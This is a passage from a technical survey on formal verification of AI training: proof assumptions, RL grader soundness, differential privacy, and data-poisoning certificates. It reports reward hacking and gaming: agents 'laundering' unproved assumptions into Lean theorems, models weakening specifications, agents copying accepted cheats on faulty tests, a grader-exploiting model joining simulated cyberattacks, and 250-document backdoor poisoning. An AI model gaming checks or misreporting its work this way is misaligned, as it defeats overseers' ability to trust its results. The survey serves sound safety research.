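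0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x

At x = 0, the loss is 0.4. Random changes to x with a standard deviation of 2 raise the average loss to about 0.473, but the smaller changes used in the proof lower it to about 0.382. The corrected theorem states its assumption for changes of the size used in the proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal theorem matches the one in the source paper. An agent that fails to prove a step can add it to the theorem as an assumption, and Lean will then accept the proof. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hypothesis laundering". In an extreme case, an agent asked to prove that training converges could assume that the gradients shrink to zero. In the paper's system, a separate auditing agent must trace every assumption to the source text or justify it as a technical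 requirement of Lean.

ProofLoom has a reviewing agent for the same purpose. On 43 difficult cases, the system proposed one incorrect repair with the reviewer and six without it. In one of the six, it got past an obstacle by restricting the problems the theorem covered.

Machine-checked results can also depend heavily on assumptions when a paper is open about them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which concerns AI coding agents that improve themselves, comes with Lean proofs of its results. Where a result depends on statistics, the statistical part is an explicit assumption, and the paper's tables identify these cases. A reader who sees only the words "machine-checked" could easily miss these assumptions.

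### Average error and safety

A language model can lower its pretraining loss by predicting the false statements people write, so convergence to a low loss would not make it honest.

Averages also hide rare failures. Even if a theorem guarantees an error rate below 1%, the model could fail on every input of a kind that makes up less than 1% of the distribution. If a trigger phrase occurs in one of every million inputs, even disastrous responses to it add at most 0.000001 to the error rate. At a billion requests a day from the same distribution, the trigger would appear about a thousand times daily. Someone who knows the phrase can put it in every request, and those requests would no longer follow the distribution the theorem assumes.

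Frontier training data often doesn't come from a single distribution. The K2 team changed its data mixture partway through pretraining, the Olmo team repeated its highest-rated pages up to seven times, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text. Bagnall and Stewart list other ways their guarantee can fail, including poisoned training data, interference with the sampling, and a change in the inputs after deployment.

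These theorems seem most useful for safety when they apply to tests. For a fixed model and a fresh test set, |H| is 1, so the bound doesn't depend on the model's size. With 40,000 independent test cases and δ set to one in a billion, the gap is at most 0.016, even for a model with 405 billion weights. If a developer compares 100 models on the same cases and picks the best, the bound rises only to 0.018. The score could be the share of harmful requests that a model agrees to help with instead of prediction error, as long as the test requests are a random sample from a clearly defined collection and the grading is right.

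Robert Sneiderman's Lean library FormalSLT (2026) includes proofs for tests whose results people check repeatedly while data are still arriving. In one example, a user scores two predictors on the same stream of data and, at each point, selects the one with the lower loss so far. The theorem bounds the selected predictor's average risk over the observations up to that point, but not its risk in future deployment.

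## Reward functions and automatic graders in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores determine which answers training makes more likely. A common method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same task and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where r₁, …, rₙ are the scores of the n answers. If the grader scores four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose the second answer is wrong and the grader accepted it by mistake. Training then pushes the model towards it exactly as hard as towards the correct one. The model will produce more answers of that kind in the next round, which gives the grader more chances to repeat its mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

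### The flipped sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue a text in a positive tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and the team trained a reward model r to predict their choices. The full reward for continuing text x with y was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of y under the model being trained, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The second term is a penalty, scaled by β, that keeps the model's output close to natural language.

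During one run, a bug from a routine reorganisation of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and training still favoured natural language (presumably because two reversals of the penalty cancelled out). In effect, the model was maximising

−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

One training run mistakenly rewarded a language model for text that human raters scored low. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

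Proof could have helped here, despite the doubts in *is anyone working on formally verified ai toolchains*, because a reorganisation should presumably leave the reward unchanged. The old code could therefore have served as the specification:

R_new(x, y) = R_old(x, y) for all x and y

If r is 2 and the penalty is 0.1, the old code gives 1.9 and the new code gives −2.1, so the proof would have failed. A test on one example would also have caught the bug. A proof can't catch a wrong sign in the specification itself, so developers can also require that a few plainly good continuations score higher than plainly bad ones.

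Another failure in the same project was not caused by a bug. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise texts and told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. On two datasets, the models copied whole sentences 71% and 98% of the time. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, but the researchers disagreed. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that raters wanted to work fast and could quickly check whether a summary was a copy. The reward model had learned what raters chose, so a proof that the code was correct would not have revealed the problem.

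### Soundness and completeness

Let V(x, y) be 1 if the grader accepts answer y to task x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the answer is really correct. A grader is sound if it accepts only correct answers, and complete if it accepts all of them:

Soundness: V(x, y) = 1 ⇒ c(x, y) = 1

Completeness: c(x, y) = 1 ⇒ V(x, y) = 1

Either property is easy to get alone, since a grader that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

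Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what happens when a grader is complete but not sound. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the average reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls while

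p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

With a sound grader, q is always zero, so the reward can rise only if the model gives more correct answers.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone is not enough to determine whether a grader is accepting wrong answers. The record contains the tasks, the answers, the verdicts and anything computed from them, and all of these would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting wrong answers therefore requires checking some accepted answers independently. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

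Some grading errors matter much more than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

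As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5% to 72% even though the grader gave reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions. With perfect grading it reached 76%. (Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.)

Grader errors are more dangerous when the model can trigger them. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic tasks, a grader accepted correct answers but also any answer that contained a particular word. The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The grader's overall error rate before training can understate this danger, because a model may rarely trigger the error at first and then learn to trigger it every time.

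Wrongly rejecting answers is usually less harmful than wrongly accepting them, but it also shapes the model's behaviour. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English.

### Tasks with an exact criterion

Exact arithmetic is a simple case where a grader can be both sound and complete. Two fractions a/b and c/d with nonzero denominators are equal exactly when ad = bc. To compare 1/2 with 0.5, a program writes 0.5 as 5/10 and checks that 1 × 10 = 2 × 5. A grader that compares answers character by character would reject this pair. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form. The audit also found a grader that accepted answers off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A proof would expose both kinds of error, but it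 would not show that the answer key is right or that the grader has extracted the intended answer from a long response.

For programs, a grader can require a proof of equivalence to a trusted reference, as Browne and colleagues did for GPU kernels. Such a grader is sound, meaning that it accepts only correct programs, if the proof's assumptions hold. Tests can accept wrong programs, such as a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. Gupta and Joshi report that in 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, an attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests. But results by Turing and Rice imply that a sound automatic grader that gives an answer for every program must reject some correct ones.

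A proof assistant can check a complete proof mechanically, even if the proof is hard to find, so a grader can run the checker. The grader's soundness then depends on the checker having no soundness bugs, and Lean had one in 2026.

An exact criterion can sometimes cover a model's reasons as well as its answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decision rules written as executable programs, so a grader can calculate whether each reason a model cites is relevant to the decision. A grader that checks only the decision would also reward a model that reached the right decision for the wrong reasons.

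### Tasks without one

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a wise decision. Honesty is also hard to specify, since a false statement may be an honest mistake and a true one may mislead. Developers therefore use a reward model trained on human choices, or a written rubric that another language model applies. A proof could show that the program adds up the rubric points correctly, but not that the answer deserved them.

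Language-model judges make many mistakes even when there is a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. When judging responses with no real content, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase.

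A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but didn't rise with a strong one. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had improved the model's rubric score while making its answers worse in ways the rubric missed.

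### Cheating by current models

Gupta and Joshi report a test of reward hacking in which 13 frontier models used software tools to complete tasks. The models exploited flaws in the grading in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Strengthening the graders and their environment cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for grading flaws before training by giving the grader many unusual answers and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version.

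The effects of reward hacking may extend beyond the graded tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers trained to exploit graders. It took part in unauthorised cyberattacks in every simulation of recent real incidents, while the version before this training never did. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour gave little sign of a problem. The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

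A grader's mistake can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

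When working alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the tests had accepted them. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also raised cheating, to 30 of 68 cases.

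Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

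The faulty test was unsound because it accepted cheats, and incomplete because it rejected correct code. A sound and complete grader would have rejected every cheat and let honest agents succeed. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show how cheating develops in training. But if developers train later models on work that such a test has accepted, the cheats will become training examples.

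### Training on formally verified tasks

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a program verifier as the grader. The model received a specification and had to write both a program and the annotations that the verifier needed to prove it correct. A model could cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove, so the grader checked that the specification was unchanged and that the proof contained no such assumptions.

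If every answer in a group fails and scores zero, all the GRPO weights are zero and the model learns nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeded. A complete proof scored between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that passed only because the model had changed the specification scored between −1 and 0, and one that assumed its conclusion scored −2 or less. Partial credit means that the model can earn something for a wrong program, but never as much as for a verified one. (*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) similarly rewards individual proof steps.)

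After training, a model with 35 billion parameters produced verified programs for 93.5% of unseen problems in one benchmark, up from 66.1%. Training with a simple pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%.

The extra checks are necessary because a grader can be unsound even when its proof checker is sound. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found that some of a model's Lean proofs passed the usual checks despite depending on an unproved placeholder. With 32 attempts per problem, a full audit of the assumptions removed 4 apparently successful proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from a search-based method.

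Once these gaps are closed, the model can't earn full marks with an invalid proof, but it can still prove the wrong statement. Ma and colleagues also had the model fix real Python projects. It had to write both a patch and a separate verified program that captured the required behaviour. The verifier could check only the program, so the team graded the patches with hidden tests. The model reached a verification rate of 88.1%, but at best 72.5% of its patches passed.

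Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement may not match the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems in 13 versions. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Many warnings concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. In another case, nobody noticed that the formal statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he had intended until an AI system found a trivial proof of it.

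Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement. If the same proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The check was a response to a theorem that had contradictory assumptions even though its translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful. In training, a model could earn rewards on such problems by looking for contradictions instead of learning to prove theorems.

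If the model also writes the specification, rewarding it for successful verification encourages it to make the specification as weak as possible, because one that allows any output is very easy to meet. *Re:Form* (2025) adds a separate reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, meaning that they cover at least the same inputs and guarantee at least as much about the outputs. *SpecRL* (2026) instead uses negative tests, rewarding a specification for ruling out wrong behaviour. As with other testing, a specification can pass every negative test and still allow a wrong output that the tests don't include.

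## Differential privacy as a proved property of training

Developers can prove that a training procedure is differentially private, meaning that no single record can change the probability of any result by much. By contrast, they can only measure how much removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

Call two datasets adjacent if one contains an extra record and they are otherwise the same. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

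P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

For ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose a phone number occurs in only one record, and a model trained without that record would have a one-in-a-billion chance of printing the number in response to a certain prompt. With the record, the chance is at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so the guarantee is weak when ε is large. The value of δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ still meets the definition, as de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*.

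The usual way to get differential privacy is to add noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients have a certain mutation, and the count is 101 with Ann's record and 100 without it. The hospital adds a random whole number z from a discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of z is proportional to e^(−0.7|z|). The published figure is 102 with probability 16.7% if Ann's record is in the data and 8.3% if it isn't. Including her record changes the probability of each possible figure by a factor of at most e^0.7, or about 2, so ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.

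Two theorems make the definition useful for training. First, further computation on a private result is just as private, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. A privately trained model can therefore answer any number of prompts without weakening the guarantee. Second, if a program runs several private procedures on the same data, the sum of their ε values is a valid ε for the whole program, and the sum of their δ values is a valid δ.

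### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary gradient descent, a single unusual record can have a very large gradient and move the weights a long way. DP-SGD, the standard private version, limits and hides each record's influence. One step works as follows:

1. The program puts each record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
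3. It shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the noisy sum by a number close to the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged because its length is only 0.5. Adding or removing one record can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size.

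Every training step weakens the privacy guarantee, but adding up the ε values greatly overstates the total privacy loss. For 1,000 steps with σ = 100 and every record in every batch, a standard bound gives each step an ε of about 0.061 with δ = 10⁻⁸, so addition gives ε ≈ 61 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the whole run.

Rényi differential privacy gives a much better total. It measures the difference between two distributions by an average that gives extra weight to the most revealing results, and a number α > 1 sets how much extra. One step then costs α/(2σ²), and the costs of the steps add up. A total cost of r converts to

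ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

After the 1,000 steps, r = 0.05α. Choosing α = 16 gives ε ≈ 1.6, again with δ = 10⁻⁵. Random batches reduce ε further, because a record doesn't affect the steps that leave it out and an attacker doesn't know which steps those are.

### Exact noise with SampCert

These theorems assume perfect Laplace or Gaussian noise. Ordinary programs draw noise as floating-point numbers, and rounding makes some values impossible. Suppose a sampler can return 0.3 but never −0.7. If the hospital publishes 100.3, the true count could be 100 but not 101, so anyone who knows the sampler's limitation learns that Ann's record is missing. Ilya Mironov described this weakness of floating-point samplers in 2012, and researchers have since used it in several attacks.

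De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a Lean library with over 12,000 lines of proof, partly to solve this problem. Its samplers return whole numbers and calculate only with whole numbers and fractions, so there is no rounding. They turn random bytes from the operating system into uniformly distributed whole numbers, then use these to make biased coins that land heads with probability e^(−x), where x is a fraction. The number of flips before the first tails, with a random sign, gives discrete Laplace noise. The program rejects "minus zero" and tries again, because otherwise zero would come up twice as often as it should. To get discrete Gaussian noise, the program draws a discrete Laplace number, keeps it with a probability that corrects the shape of the distribution, and otherwise starts over.

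Such loops are awkward to reason about because they have no maximum number of rounds. For the coin flips, the proof shows that the probability of stopping at n reaches its correct value after enough rounds and then stays there. The proof that discrete Gaussian noise gives privacy uses Fourier analysis from Lean's mathematical library.

SampCert also has an abstract privacy interface, because researchers use several versions of differential privacy. Each version bounds privacy loss with a number, and it fits the interface if these bounds add when procedures are combined and don't increase when an output is processed further. A procedure that always returns the same answer must also have a bound of zero, a procedure that meets one bound must meet every larger one, and each bound must convert to some ε and δ. A proof that uses only these properties holds for every version that fits. For example,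 a Lean proof of fewer than 50 lines shows that a histogram with k bins has a total bound of γ if the noisy count in each bin has a bound of γ/k. De Medeiros and colleagues connected the interface to two versions, one with δ = 0 and one closely related to Rényi privacy.

Lean can't directly run a mathematical description of a probability distribution, so the samplers use a small language whose basic operations return a value, run one step after another, draw a random byte, or repeat a loop. Five C++ functions, 57 lines in total, run programs in this language and are part of the trusted base. Amazon Web Services instead translates the samplers from Lean into Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) and then into Python. It runs them in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, according to the *SampCert* project page (Tristan, 2024). The verified samplers are more than twice as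 fast as an earlier Python implementation of the discrete Gaussian.

Amazon has deployed only SampCert's samplers. Its existing software for private queries is part of a highly optimised database and would be harder to replace with SampCert's verified queries. Those queries compute statistics such as histograms, means and maxima, and they don't include DP-SGD. To use SampCert's noise in training, a developer would first have to round the gradients to whole multiples of a small unit. The proofs also don't cover timing, so a sampler could leak information if large noise values took longer to draw.

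### Keeping track of the privacy budget

Privacy libraries often treat ε as a budget. A component called a privacy filter runs an analysis only if enough of the budget remains, and subtracts the ε it uses before running it. With a budget of 1, the filter would allow two analyses that use 0.4 each and reject a third like them. The user may choose each analysis after seeing the earlier answers, so a proof has to cover every strategy the user could follow.

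Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) developed Clutch-DP, a logic for such proofs, in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*. A proof in this logic can split the privacy budget and use it up but cannot copy it. If a filter failed to subtract the budget an analysis used, the proof would get stuck at the next analysis because no budget would be left to cover it. The team also verified a cache that stores noisy answers. Repeating a stored answer uses no more of the budget, while drawing fresh noise each time would let a user average the noise away.

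For some methods, adding up the privacy loss of each step isn't enough. AboveThreshold takes a series of questions about whether a count exceeds a threshold, adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and stops at the first yes. Its privacy loss doesn't depend on the number of "no" answers, but adding up the loss from every question would give no finite limit. Paper proofs about methods of this kind have often been wrong. *LightDP* (Zhang and Kifer, 2016), which introduced an earlier verification tool, noted errors in many published variants of a closely related method. Haselwarter and colleagues checked their proof of AboveThreshold in Rocq.

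A verified filter could keep a training loop within its privacy budget, provided that the privacy loss of each step was reported correctly. But the team's case studies don't include DP-SGD, and their proofs are about programs in a small research language rather than the Python libraries that inspired those programs.

### Rényi privacy in Isabelle

The work closest to DP-SGD is Sato's *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, a draft from October 2026 with 18,043 lines of Isabelle. It covers Gaussian noise on real numbers, the addition of Rényi costs, and the conversion to ε and δ. It also includes a training loop with random batches and clipping. After T steps, the proved bound on the Rényi cost is

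T × ln(1 − q + q·e^(2α(α − 1)/σ²)) / (α − 1)

Sato calls this bound rough. For small q, it shrinks in proportion to q, while the best-known bound shrinks in proportion to q². Cutting q from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore lowers this bound about tenfold and the best-known bound about a hundredfold. A developer who relied on the Isabelle theorem would have to add far more noise than necessary.

The verified loop also differs from ordinary DP-SGD in that it adds noise to each clipped gradient separately and updates the weights after each one, so an empty batch gets no noise. Sato uses this to construct a counterexample to the lemma behind the better bound. If the dataset is empty, the weights never change, so any change proves that a record is present. Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients even when the batch is empty, so the counterexample fails. The argument for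 the rough bound should also work when the noise is added to the sum, but the Isabelle proof doesn't cover that case.

| Part of DP-SGD | SampCert | Clutch-DP | Sato |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random batches | No | No | Yes, with a rough bound |
| Gradient clipping | No | No | Yes |
| Noise | Discrete Gaussian and Laplace | Discrete Laplace | Real-valued Gaussian, added to each gradient |
| Adding up costs | Yes | Yes, while the program runs | Yes |
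| Code in use | Samplers at Amazon | No | No |

None of the three projects proves the tighter privacy bound that holds when batches are sampled at random, and none covers the floating-point gradients and noise of a program running on a GPU.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team used an ordinary implementation and did the privacy calculation in software. They applied DP-SGD from the start of pretraining because private fine-tuning doesn't protect anything the original model has already memorised.

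The noise makes very large batches necessary. VaultGemma's σ was about 0.614, so the noise across its billion weights had a total length of about 0.614 × √10⁹ × C, or 19,000C. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can't be longer than 1,000C, so the noise would be much larger than the sum. Google trained VaultGemma with an average batch of 517,989 sequences for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 chips.

A record in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. The pipeline split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and identical sequences count as separate records. If a text fills seven sequences, removing them one at a time multiplies the bound by e² seven times, giving e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The text's real influence may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer gives a useful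 limit. Removing a document before packing could also shift the text in many later sequences, so the guarantee for sequences doesn't directly give one for documents.

The VaultGemma team tested for memorisation by prompting each model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50 tokens. They counted exact matches and those within an edit distance of 10%. VaultGemma produced none, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, produced some. If the passages were an independent random sample, zero matches in a million would put the true rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Other prompts could still extract memorised text.

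Differential privacy made VaultGemma perform much worse. The table compares it with a similar-sized model from Google and with OpenAI's older GPT-2, neither of which was trained with differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
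| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest for trivia. That may be partly because many trivia answers appear in few records, and DP-SGD can't distinguish a useful rare fact from a private one. (Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the entire difference.)

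### A divisor that the proof leaves out

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but most programs then divide this sum. Dividing by a constant that the developer fixed in advance doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is only further computation on a differentially private result. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods instead divide by a number that depends on the private data. Some use the expected batch size Nq, where N is the number of records, and others use the actual size of each batch. The usual proof doesn't cover either choice.

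The noise can reveal the divisor. Suppose one dataset has 4 records and another has 5, every batch includes every record, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. After the division, the standard deviation is 0.25 for the smaller dataset and 0.20 for the larger. One weight wouldn't reveal much, but a model with 20,000 weights gets 20,000 independent noise values in each step. An attacker who knows the records can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.5%, which is easily enough to tell 0.25 from 0.20. Yet for σ = 10, the usual proof implies that even the best attacker would guess the right dataset only 52% of the time.

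Wang and colleagues audited four published methods in a similar setting, with 4 or 5 images, σ = 10 and a single training step. All four leaked more than the usual proof allows. Three of them use Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. The team audited those three with a version of Opacus that divides as the methods' papers describe, rather than the version in the methods' own code.

Different versions of Opacus have divided by the actual batch size, the expected batch size, or the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. With rounding down, adding one record usually leaves the divisor unchanged. At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, for example, datasets of 60,000 and 60,001 records both give a divisor of 600. But 60,099 records give 600 and 60,100 give 601, and differential privacy has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets.

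A strong reply is that dividing by the expected batch size, Nq, reveals only the number of records, which is often public. Privacy researchers also use definitions in which adjacent datasets have the same size, because another record or a blank replaces the original. Nq is then the same for both datasets, so dividing by it causes no additional privacy loss. VaultGemma's privacy calculation uses the definition with a blank.

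The effect also becomes very small for large datasets. An attacker who sees every update of a model with n weights over T steps can measure the scale of the noise with a relative error of about 1/√(2nT), while adding one record to a dataset of N records changes that scale by a fraction of about 1/N. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences, so even if its divisor did depend on N, the attacker's measurement would be about 900 times too coarse to detect one more sequence. Earlier auditors found that Opacus's privacy calculation was accurate for large datasets, but for a small one it reported an ε of about 1.2 where they measured about 2.5.

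The reply works well for VaultGemma, but not for every published guarantee. By the same estimate, training a model of 1.5 million weights for 10,000 steps on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST would be enough to reveal an extra record. If a paper claims to hide whether a record is present and its program divides by Nq, the claimed ε is wrong. The reply also doesn't cover division by the actual batch size, which varies from step to step and isn't public. The developer can easily fix the program by dividing by a fixed constant instead, since a small change in the constant changes the learning rate only slightly.

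A machine-checked proof about the noisy sum would be valid but still miss this problem. To catch it, an implementation proof would also have to cover the division and show that the divisor is the same for any two adjacent datasets. The proof would also have to match how the program draws its batches. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), who had already pointed out the problem with the expected batch size, warn in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* against sampling batches one way and calculating privacy as if they were sampled another way. Some programs have done this by shuffling the data but reporting the guarantee for independent random batches.

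### Single records and shared facts

Differential privacy is most useful for safety when the harmful information is in a single record, such as a leaked password or one patient's diagnosis. Its bound on any one record's influence holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and even if the developer publishes the weights. Tests for memorisation can't provide this guarantee. The same bound limits what one poisoned record can do, although it weakens quickly as an attacker adds more.

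The guarantee does not stop a model from learning what many records have in common. If a phone number appears in a hundred records, the bound for ε = 2 is a factor of e²⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. A model can learn attack instructions that appear on thousands of web pages, or common falsehoods and prejudices, just as it learns grammar. Lowering ε would reduce each page's influence, but it would also make the model worse at learning everything else from the data.

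## Bounds on how far a few training records can change a model

Anyone who publishes web pages may be adding text to a future training set, and an attacker can publish many pages. Developers would therefore like a guarantee that holds for several malicious records at once. Let A be the training procedure, D the training set and x an input. The guarantee is that

A(D′) and A(D) give the same answer to x, for every D′ that differs from D by at most k records

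A proof can guarantee that a model's answer stays the same when its training data differs by up to a stated number of records. Adding or removing a record counts as one difference, so altering a record counts as two. Under a weaker guarantee, the answer can change, but some measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer, stays within a stated bound. Researchers call a proof of either guarantee a certificate, and they call an attack that tampers with training records data poisoning.

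The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use such a certificate. If an attacker has already changed up to k records in D, the clean dataset is one of the datasets D′ that the certificate covers, so the model gives the same answer it would have given without the attack.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to implant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to make the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger.

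The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, and they ran each combination three times.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger showed the same pattern. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

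Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. Later evidence on model size is mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks on coding agents succeeded more often as the models grew. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which used public discussions to shift a model's preferences, larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning.

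Souly and colleagues found 250 documents that, when added to the training data, changed their models' answers to prompts containing a trigger. No valid certificate for those models could therefore guarantee that adding 250 documents would leave the answers to all prompts unchanged. A developer who wants such a certificate has to use a different training method.

### Group privacy

Differentially private training is one option, because its limit on the influence of one record extends to k records if one adds them one at a time. Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dⱼ the dataset after the attacker has added j records. Write Pⱼ for the probability that training on Dⱼ produces a model with some unwanted behaviour. Then

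Pₖ ≤ e^ε × Pₖ₋₁ + δ

and applying the same inequality to Pₖ₋₁, Pₖ₋₂ and so on gives

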